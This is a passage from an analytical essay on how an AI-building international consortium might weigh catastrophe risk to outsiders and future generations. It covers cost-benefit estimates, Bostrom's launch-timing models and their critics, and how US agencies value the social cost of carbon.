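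Firms also overlook gains, because much of a useful product's value goes to customers who would have paid more for it. A company selling a cure for malaria would count its revenue but not the full value of the lives it saved. This could make it both too cautious about a cure with a small risk of side effects and too willing to launch a product that endangered people who would never be its customers.

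## Does it matter whether a catastrophe would kill the members too?

An extinction-level catastrophe would kill a consortium's members along with everyone else, so their governments would want to prevent one even if they cared nothing for foreigners. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would wipe out humanity in 25 years, it would be in a single country's interest to deflect it alone, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, describes asteroid defence as a "best-shot" good. One successful interception protects everyone, so it doesn't matter much if most countries contribute nothing.

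The argument also applies to a developer with no rival, whose caution alone would protect everyone from its systems. But a consortium won't know for certain that a disaster is coming. It will probably face a few per cent chance of one and have precautions that may not work, so it will have to decide how much its own citizens should give up to reduce the risk.

### The selfish case for prevention

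In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics), they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

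They then consider a package of precautions that includes AI safety research, prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. A global catastrophe that killed five billion people in a world of fewer than nine billion would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. If the package lowered the ten-year risk of such a catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025.

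The weakest number here is the tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about any particular precaution. Their best guess is half a percentage point. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The AI part of the package would cost no more than about $10 billion. Even on the cautious figures, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000.

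A consortium would have reason to spend more on precautions than one country would. Shulman and Thornley describe a precaution that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by the same tenth of a percentage point. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost. If we value lives in the other eight founding states of MacAskill's consortium at half the American rate, the nine countries together would gain about $1.06 trillion, just enough to justify the cost.

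*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

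He then builds a model in which AI poses a one-time risk of extinction some years from now, and a society chooses how much of its GDP to spend each year on reducing it. He runs the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. The risk is never above 2%, and he gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

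These figures look too high for the value of life that Jones starts from. In his central case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That would cost each American about $134,000 in total. But even at $10 million per life, removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch probably arises because the model includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

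A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. Jones values a life at about $7.5 million at the end of that period, when a typical 40-year-old would have 30 years left instead of 40. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.11 percentage points. In Jones's central case, where the risk is 1%, the spending would lower it by only about 0.03 points, which isn't enough. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the same spending would lower it by about 0.17 points and would be worthwhile. So self-interest can justify spending this much, but only if the risk is higher than 1% or precautions work better than Jones assumes.

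The spending is selfish only in that a society pays to protect its own living people. One citizen paying $8,500 would hardly change anyone's risk, so a government has to collect the money and spend it on everyone's behalf. This doesn't establish whether governments actually do so.

### What the United States pays to stop an asteroid

The economist Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, replies to Jones by looking at what governments have spent on defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone. She doubts that Covid spending is a good guide, because people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. No country can keep the benefits of asteroid defence to itself.

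Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that might cause civilisation to collapse at 1 in 700,000. The yearly chance of a smaller "city-killer" is 1 in 20,000, and it would have a 2% chance of hitting the United States, which covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. Together, these give a yearly risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that American spending has halved this risk, mainly through NASA's DART mission, which pushed a harmless asteroid onto a new path in 2022. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to each of 340 million Americans by 12 in a million, saving about 4,100 lives on average. She generously estimates the cost at $3 billion, so the United States paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

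The calculation is much rougher than this tenfold gap suggests. It treats a city-killer that lands anywhere in the United States as killing every American. Those smaller strikes would kill a tiny fraction of the population, and leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million.

The assumption that the spending halved the risk is also a guess, and it may be too generous for the largest asteroids. By 2009, NASA was already close to finding 90% of the objects at least a kilometre across, according to a National Academy of Sciences report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009). Much of the protection against a global disaster may therefore have come before the spending that Chevalier counts. DART also moved an asteroid only large enough to destroy a city. The table shows how much these two assumptions matter.

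| Assumptions | Implied value of an American life |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's estimate | $0.75 million |
| Leaving out city-killers | $1.2 million |
| Spending cut the risk by a tenth, not a half | $3.7 million |
| Both changes | $6.2 million |

With both changes, most of the gap disappears. On the other hand, Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk is permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting thirty years would divide every figure in the table by three, apart from the cost of maintaining the defences.

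Her assumption of constant returns to scale is harder to fix. It means that every dollar buys the same reduction in risk. But the $0.75 million per life is an average, and a sensible government would look at what the next dollar buys. If the first $2 billion had saved nearly all of the 4,100 lives and the last $1 billion only 133, that last billion would have cost $7.5 million per life. Stopping there would have been exactly right by Jones's standard, even though the average cost per life was ten times lower.

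Spending has continued since Chevalier wrote. Congress gave NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, $300 million for 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A congressional committee has backed another $283.7 million for 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026). Adding both sums to Chevalier's total would raise her implied value only to about $0.9 million, and the telescope should lower the risk further.

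Chevalier seems right in her broader conclusion that governments probably spend less on shared threats than the value they themselves place on life would justify, although the size of the shortfall is very uncertain. Lack of public support doesn't explain the shortfall, since in a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60% of American adults wanted NASA to give asteroid defence top priority and only 9% thought it shouldn't do the work at all. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, also questions whether the two are equivalent.

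Countries also leave asteroid defence to each other. Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. The asteroid evidence may therefore understate how much a consortium would do to prevent a catastrophe. A consortium that builds the only dangerous system can't rely on anyone else to make it safe, the way Belgium can rely on NASA. It would also have caused any disaster itself, and voters might punish that more harshly than a failure to stop an asteroid.

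However, a consortium that delays AI out of caution gives up medicines and growth as well as money, while NASA gives up only money when it tracks an asteroid. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a government can't treat safety as a separate budget item. The economist Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that nobody is slowing AI down, because it is too valuable.

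Public spending on AI safety is far below what the selfish calculations suggest. CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing advanced AI, has about $15 million for 2026, and the White House has requested $27 million for 2027. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the government has already assigned it. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and will have £60 million a year until 2030, according to DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department. CAISI's 2026 budget comes to about 4 cents per American, and the British institute's 2025/26 budget to about 94 pence per Briton. Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year, nearly 7,000 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

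The comparison leaves out what companies and other agencies spend, and a testing centre couldn't usefully spend $100 billion. But two of a consortium's likely founders are spending very little to protect their own citizens from a danger those citizens would fully share. A consortium might do better with a dedicated safety budget and much better information, though it would still depend on the same finance ministries for money.

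### When the members have a shield

Members would have as much to lose from extinction as anyone else, but a catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors and may spare some countries more than others. Members would tend to be rich, with good hospitals, large reserves of food and money, and strong cyber defences. They would also have early access to the consortium's AI systems, which might design a vaccine or repair vulnerable software before an attack spread.

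In the earlier example, members and outsiders would each gain 10 from a successful launch, while in a catastrophe members would lose 90 and outsiders 910. Suppose these protections cut the members' loss to 30 but do nothing for outsiders. Members would then accept a risk of up to 10/40, or 25%, instead of 10%. The world as a whole would gain 20 or lose 940, so its limit would still be about 2%.

Protecting the members, for example with better hospitals, makes the disaster slightly less harmful overall, but it also makes the launch more likely. If the risk were 15%, unprotected members would expect to lose 5 and would refuse to launch. Protected members would expect to gain 4 and would go ahead, leaving outsiders worse off by 128 on average.

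The example is harsh because it assumes a disaster with survivors would be as bad for outsiders as extinction. If the outsiders' loss were 300 instead of 910, the world's limit would rise to nearly 6%, but the members' limit would still be more than four times as high.

Protection from a catastrophe would also weaken the selfish case for preventing it. Shulman and Thornley reach their $646 billion by assuming that Americans are as likely as anyone else to die in a global catastrophe, and that this chance is at least 56%. On their cautious figures, the $400 billion package would stop paying for itself if wealth and medicine lowered that chance below about 34%. On their more favourable figures, it would still be worthwhile at about 3%. Well-protected countries could therefore still have good reason to pay for cheap, effective precautions, but they would be the first to drop expensive ones.

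### One launch, several possible disasters

A consortium couldn't choose which kind of disaster to risk, because the same system might escape human control or help a terrorist build a virus that killed hundreds of millions. Jones makes a similar distinction between dangers from bad actors and dangers from an "alien" intelligence more powerful than people. The risk that members would accept then depends on the relative likelihood of each kind of disaster. The table continues the example, with members losing 90 from extinction and 30 from a lesser disaster.

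| Share of possible catastrophes that would mostly spare members | Members' acceptable risk | World's acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Half | 14% | 2% |
| Nine in ten | 22% | 2% |
| All | 25% | 2% |

Members' fear of extinction therefore also gives outsiders some protection from lesser disasters, but only if extinction makes up a large part of the danger. Suppose a launch carried a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a disaster that mostly spared members. The members would gain 3.5 on average and would go ahead, while the world as a whole would lose about 129 on average. A rule that capped only the risk of extinction, even at 1%, would allow this launch.

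Members might also overestimate how well protected they are, because disasters spread. Covid-19 reached almost every community in the world. The United States has 4% of the world's people and some of its best hospitals, yet it had about 1.3 million of the 7 million recorded deaths, or roughly 18%. The true share is lower because other countries counted their dead less completely, but American wealth clearly didn't keep the disease out. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the country $16 trillion.

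Nuclear war is a more extreme case. Smoke from burning cities could cool the planet enough to destroy most crops, even in countries that nobody had attacked. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's own figure is lower, though still in the billions, and some researchers doubt that the climate would change so much.

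Early access to AI doesn't guarantee protection either. IFP describes the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two American models that could carry out large cyberattacks with much less human help than earlier ones. Weeks later, the US agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still couldn't use Mythos. A consortium would have to get its defences to nine governments and to the hospitals and power companies that needed them.

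If members took these dangers seriously, they would become more cautious. Suppose a disaster abroad had an even chance of spreading back to them in full. Their average loss would rise from 30 to 60, and their acceptable risk would fall from 25% to 14%. If the disaster were certain to spread back, their acceptable risk would return to 10%, the lowest this effect can bring it in the example. That is still about five times the risk the world as a whole would accept, because outsiders receive so little of the gain.

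Some disasters might not hurt the members. Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that don't end in death, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power. The owners of the most powerful AI could come out of such a disaster richer and safer. If they lost nothing, the formula for acceptable risk would set no limit, and members would go ahead even if the catastrophe were certain to follow a failed launch, unless their conscience or someone else's power stopped them.

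### Would the same precautions prevent both?

Many precautions work against disasters of every size. Shulman and Thornley note that their package would also prevent catastrophes that killed fewer than five billion people, and they argue that its pandemic measures are justified even without the risk of extinction. If a pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. A consortium that tested its systems thoroughly for fear of extinction would probably also catch faults that could cause a smaller disaster abroad.

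Protecting people alive today and protecting future generations don't always call for the same measures, though. Ord estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's future at only 0.1%. Someone who cared only about the second risk would do much less about nuclear weapons than someone who wanted to save lives. But someone who wanted to save lives would have less reason to build refuges, because a well-stocked bunker might let humanity recover from a catastrophe but would save few of the people alive at the time.

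The two kinds of danger from AI that Jones describes call for different precautions. A system that reliably obeyed its users would be much less likely to seize control from humanity, but it would also obey a user who wanted to attack a foreign power grid. Preventing such an attack takes precautions such as checking who the users are and refusing certain requests, and members might see less need for these if the likely targets were abroad.

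The members could also spend their money protecting themselves instead of preventing the disaster. Suppose the risk in the example is 12%, with losses of 90 to members and 910 to outsiders, and the consortium can afford only one of two measures. Better testing would cut the risk to 8%, which is worth 3.6 to the members on average. Stockpiles and defences for the members alone would cut their loss in a disaster from 90 to 30, which is worth 7.2 to them on average. If they considered only their own interests, they would buy the stockpiles. Outsiders would get nothing from that choice, while the testing would have been worth about 36 to them.

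## How does ignoring future generations change the decision to wait?

Consortium members and outsiders are all alive now and aging, so both groups could lose from a delay. If AI could cure most diseases, delaying it by ten years would make it too late for some 600 million people, since about 170,000 people die every day. People born in the next century would lose much less from the delay. They need humanity to survive, but if it does, AI will already exist when they are born, even if it arrived ten years late.

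Suppose humanity could last another 10,000 years. A 30-year delay would take at most 0.3% of that time from later generations, while extinction would take all of it. Anyone who counts future lives would therefore accept the delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. But with that delay, a 60-year-old hoping for a cure would probably die before it came.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to count those lives. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count too. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* defends a version of the first view on the grounds that a stranger you leave to drown has a complaint against you, whereas nobody exists to complain if you fail to create a happy person. On this view, extinction is terrible because it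 kills eight billion people, and the absence of future generations makes it no worse.

### When to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the simplest model of the choice, which comes from D. Binder's 2021 work. The only aim in this model is to reach a safe launch of advanced AI. Until someone launches one, humanity faces a *background hazard*, δ, the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys it. A safe launch ends that hazard for good, and a failed launch kills everyone. The chance that a launch fails, p, falls by a fraction ε each year as safety research advances.

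Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by ε × p. But there is a chance δ that another disaster strikes first, which would throw away a launch that had a 1 − p chance of going well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as εp is greater than δ(1 − p). The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

p = δ/(δ + ε).

Calculus gives the same answer. The chance of surviving to time t and then launching safely is e<sup>−δt</sup>(1 − p), which is highest at this value of p.

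If safety research cuts the risk from launching by 10% a year, and humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of being destroyed by something else, a planner who wants humanity to survive should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. A government that cared only about its own country, and saw a 1% yearly chance of that country being destroyed in a war, would launch when the risk was still about 9%.

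The rule can also be extended from states to individual lives, which Binder's model does not cover. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year whatever their age, which gives them an average of 40 years left to live. Suppose too that a safe launch would nearly end that danger for all of them, and that they care only about living to see one. They would launch at a risk of 20%.

| What the decision-maker wants to preserve | Background hazard | Launches at a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
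|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 39 years |
| A state that fears war | 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| The people alive today (extension) | 2.5% | 20% | None | 9 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, an immediate launch gives both humanity and each living person an 80% chance of a good outcome. Waiting 30 years would raise humanity's chance to 96% but lower a living person's chance of seeing a safe launch to 47%. Admitting more countries to the consortium wouldn't resolve this conflict, because people in countries such as India and Kenya could also die before the launch.

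The rule treats the pace of safety research as fixed, but a developer can influence it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that can pause, leaving only the background hazard, and finds that a pause is worthwhile when it prevents more danger later than it adds in the meantime. Each month of waiting is worth more if the laboratory devotes more computing power to safety. A consortium that stopped training new models but did little safety research would get the drawbacks of a delay but little of the benefit.

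### Where the 97% figure comes from

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for urging concern for the distant future, bases his 2026 paper entirely on the person-affecting view. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe launch would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for the rest of their lives, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

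If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. The living would gain 1,360 years on average from success and lose 40 from failure, so the highest risk of failure they would accept is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the maximum would be 20/60, or 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He doesn't present this as the whole answer. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote "I would not argue that this is the correct stance" and called it one possible component of a more complex view. He also denied that the simple model shows a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy.

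Other people do base their case mainly on benefits to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) justifies faster development largely by the medicine and prosperity it would bring to billions of them.

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. If waiting is possible, even a completely selfish person should be far more careful. Bostrom's next model lets the launch risk fall over time and counts the years people live before the launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a limit of 19%, close to the 20% from the extended version of Binder's rule. If AI would add only 20 years of life, the limit is about 6%.

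### How long would the living wait?

The next table applies Bostrom's formula and Binder's rule to a launch risk that starts at 20%. Progress compounds once a year in this table, so some waits are slightly shorter than in the first table.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | People alive today launch | A planner guarding humanity launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once, at 20% | After 79 years, at 9% |
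| 10% | After 8 months, at 19% | After 29 years, at 0.9% |
| 50% | After 2.6 years, at 3% | After 7 years, at 0.1% |
| 90% | After 1.3 years, at 1% | After 2.7 years, at 0.04% |

Living people prefer a short wait both when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because they soon get most of the benefit of waiting. The planner always prefers to wait longer, but the difference shrinks from 79 years to less than 18 months as research speeds up. Faster safety research is therefore one of the few things that would bring the interests of the living and the unborn closer together.

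Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. A developer with no rival can take that pause more easily than one in a race. If progress stayed fast for longer than he assumes, the best pause would be longer too.

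Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its launch risk. The best policy is then to launch soon after repeated passes and to wait after failures. He notes that tests like these can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less useful to a consortium trying to show that its risk was below 1%.

Discounting can favor either an earlier or a later launch. If people care less about years that are further away, centuries of extra life lose most of their appeal, while the danger of dying soon matters nearly as much as before. A discount rate of 3% a year, the lower of the rates that Shulman and Thornley used, reduces the limit from 19% to 15%. But if life after a safe launch would also be twice as good as life today, the same discount rate raises the limit from 19% to 25%, because an impatient person wants the better life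 to start soon.

People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately. Bostrom applies a typical estimate of this effect from health economics to the choice between launching now and never launching, and the limit falls only from 97% to 93%. But nobody can know whether estimates made for ordinary lifespans still hold for 1,400 years.

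The assumption of a constant death rate is a bigger problem. At 2.5% a year, about 205 million people would die in the first year. In fact, about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. At the actual death rate, Binder's rule gives the living a limit of about 7% instead of 20%, though the limit would rise as today's population aged. With a starting risk of 20%, they would have reason to wait several years instead of eight months.

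### The old, the sick and the poor

People also vary widely around the average. Under the extended rule, someone with ten years left to live would launch at a 50% risk, while someone with sixty years left would wait until the risk fell to about 14%. A person with a terminal illness might reasonably accept almost any risk.

Bostrom argues that poor people have reason to want an earlier launch too, much as Jones found that they would accept more risk for growth. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their lives are shorter. If policy gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best launch date moves earlier still.

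Bostrom rejects the reply that people who have reached about seventy have had a full life, so extra years for them matter less than the danger to the young. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

As with growth, the argument from poverty applies only to people who would share in the benefits, and Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the leading country's citizens would benefit more. If only the nine founding states got the treatments, a launch would still raise the world's average life expectancy at any risk below 76%, but it would shorten the expected lives of the other nine-tenths of humanity at any risk above zero.

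### What the critics say

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the forum discussion that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper without its caveats. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the 1,400-year estimate in its headline, though the article called it theoretical. Bostrom had told forum readers that he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point.

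Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He replied that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis aimed at reducing extinction risk, which he had set aside. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means a government couldn't use the paper's results as a guide to what its citizens want.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's approach to asking what a sociopath should do. Any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a small hope of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each taken a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have had an 11% chance of surviving all ten gambles. Bostrom could answer that one successful gamble would remove the reason for the next, but later generations would still have that reason if the early gambles failed to deliver long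 life.

Another reader offered a thought experiment that shows what the person-affecting calculation leaves out. It compares a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random. In both cases, every living person has a 3% chance of surviving and survivors live for 1,400 years, so the simple model rates the two launches equally. But the second would leave about 250 million people who could have children and rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. That is a reason to reject the second launch, but it doesn't explain why humanity's survival should count for nothing in the first.

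In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of his limits a "deniability clause", because it lets him disown conclusions that he chose to publish first. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's paper has no place for this concern. He also notes that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A worldwide vote would protect outsiders much better than a vote among nine governments, but it would protect future generations only if the voters chose to consider them.

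Several readers asked why AI should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough from ordinary medicine or weaker AI could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. If medicine alone cut the yearly death rate to 0.07%, the limit for the living under Binder's rule would be 0.7%, slightly stricter than the limit for humanity as a whole. Bostrom finds a smaller effect when he includes a 3% discount rate and better lives after launch, because people would still be impatient for those better lives.

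### Do children and grandchildren fill the gap?

A consortium's leaders and voters have families, so they might protect future people even without a moral theory about them. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for her sake.

This argument works only for relatives who are already alive. A 30-year-old who hopes for grandchildren has a reason to prefer a safer launch, and grandchildren who don't exist yet give no reason to hurry. Love for descendants therefore favours waiting when it extends to those not yet born.

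The effect of ignoring future generations depends on how much people would sacrifice for them. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The table also shows the launch date that a planner guarding humanity would choose, and what each date would mean for humanity if the background hazard were 0.1% a year.

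| Launch after | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people alive today | Humanity's chance of a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 19% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 11 years | 6% | 1,006 years | 93% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 years | 96% |

If people alive today gave up 10% of their life expectancy, they would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement that the planner wants. To achieve the remaining fifth, they would have to give up 38% in total. So they could make a large difference even if they cared less about future generations than about themselves.

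The actual sacrifice could be smaller still, because these figures use the same exaggerated death rate. Even if a tenth of today's people died during an 11-year wait, the rest would face a launch risk of only 6%. Someone alive today would have about an 84% chance of living to see a safe launch, compared with 81% for a launch after 8 months. Living people would then have selfish reasons to wait the 11 years, although the tenth who died first, most of them old or ill, would get none of the benefits they had hoped for.

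It's hard to tell whether people care enough about future generations to go beyond that. Habryka suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. He was confident that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe, even though no living person would die sooner. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad.

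These observations are compatible, because people can be horrified by the end of humanity and still do little to prevent it, particularly when the sacrifice is immediate and the danger uncertain. People also care less about more distant descendants. They might care about their great-grandchildren, but most of the people whom extinction would prevent from living would come long after them. Concern for descendants probably closes part of the gap, but it can have an effect only if the consortium turns that private concern into a limit on launch risk.

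### When future people would want AI sooner

Waiting can be worse for future generations, because something other than AGI could destroy humanity in the meantime. A background hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century. If the hazard were 1% a year, a planner protecting humanity would launch AGI at a risk of 9%, just like the state that fears war. The hazard could rise that high if AI systems just short of AGI made biological weapons easy to build. Bostrom cites this danger as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist.

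The hazard could also be lower. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years is about 0.03% a year. If that were the only other danger, the planner would wait until the launch risk fell to 0.3%. A consortium that argued for speed because of other threats would therefore need to show that those threats could end humanity.

The case for an earlier launch also depends on whether AI is the best protection available. Vaccines and early detection of new pathogens could lower the background hazard without any launch risk, which would make a longer wait safer. But a delay doesn't benefit future people if safety research has stalled. Under Binder's rule, even humanity's planner would launch at a risk of 50% if the launch risk fell by only 0.1% a year and the background hazard were also 0.1%. This result assumes that only AI could ever reduce the other dangers.

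Bostrom warns that a coordinated international body might keep postponing the launch forever. If its leaders were always fairly young and healthy, each new group could have reasons to wait a few more decades, and no rival would force a decision. In Binder's model, the limit on acceptable risk stays fixed while the risk falls, so a consortium that followed the rule would eventually launch, but one that kept lowering its limit might never do so. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a delay of about 220 years would reduce humanity's chance of survival by 20%, as much as launching today at a 20% risk.

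## How much do governments count foreign and future lives in practice?

A consortium's members might limit the risks they impose on outsiders and later generations even without a self-interested reason to. Governments already make calculations that show how far they take such people into account. Before a government issues a regulation or funds a large project, officials often add up its gains and losses in money, and they have to decide whose to include. Economists say that the people they include have *standing*. Officials leave everyone else out of the sum, however badly the policy affects them.

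Suppose a regulation costs American companies $20 for every ton of carbon dioxide it prevents, and each ton does $7 of damage in the United States and $43 of damage elsewhere. If the government counts only the damage in the United States, the regulation loses $13 a ton and the government should drop it, but if it counts all the damage, the regulation gains $30 a ton.

The damage figures in this example are official estimates compared in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The estimates put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $50 for the whole world and $7 for the United States alone.

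### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads throughout the atmosphere and stays there for centuries, so the estimate depends on how much officials count harm to foreigners and on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value they place on future damage.

The main American instructions on both questions are in Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7% and to focus on costs and benefits to Americans, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. They could report effects abroad, but only separately. The Obama administration was the first to use the social cost of carbon directly. It counted damage worldwide because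 emissions do harm worldwide, and it dropped the 7% rate. Later administrations changed both choices. The table gives each administration's values for a ton emitted in 2020, in the dollars of slightly different years.

| Administration | Value per ton | Discount rate | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (2016) | $42 | 3% | The world's |
| Trump, first term | $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% | Americans' |
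| Biden (2021, interim) | $51 | 3% | The world's |
| Biden (2023) | $190 | 2% | The world's |
| Trump, second term (since May 2025) | No official value | – | Americans', with few exceptions |

The journalist Lisa Friedman puts the social cost of carbon in Trump's first term at less than $5, between the two official figures. Excluding harm to foreigners divided the estimate by about seven, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% divided it by about seven again. The increase to $190 came partly from newer climate models and partly from a lower discount rate. With the same newer models, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated $120 at a 2.5% discount rate and $340 at 1.5%.

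OMB rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023. It set the standard discount rate at 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies were to consider all of a regulation's relevant effects, including those resulting from its impact on foreign entities, and in some cases could take a global perspective, according to a version of the same comparison from the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

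Even the global values didn't count everyone equally. The EPA's 2023 estimate valued a death in proportion to the average income of the country where it occurred, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counted a tenth as much as an American death. This is because losses were measured by what people can afford to pay to avoid them.

Global values do not necessarily reflect concern for foreigners, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* gives two self-interested reasons for using them: damage abroad may affect Americans, and American emissions cuts may persuade other countries to make cuts that benefit the United States. Critics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. A consortium would have even less reason to expect reciprocity, because outsiders would have no advanced AI projects of their own to make safer in return.

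### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

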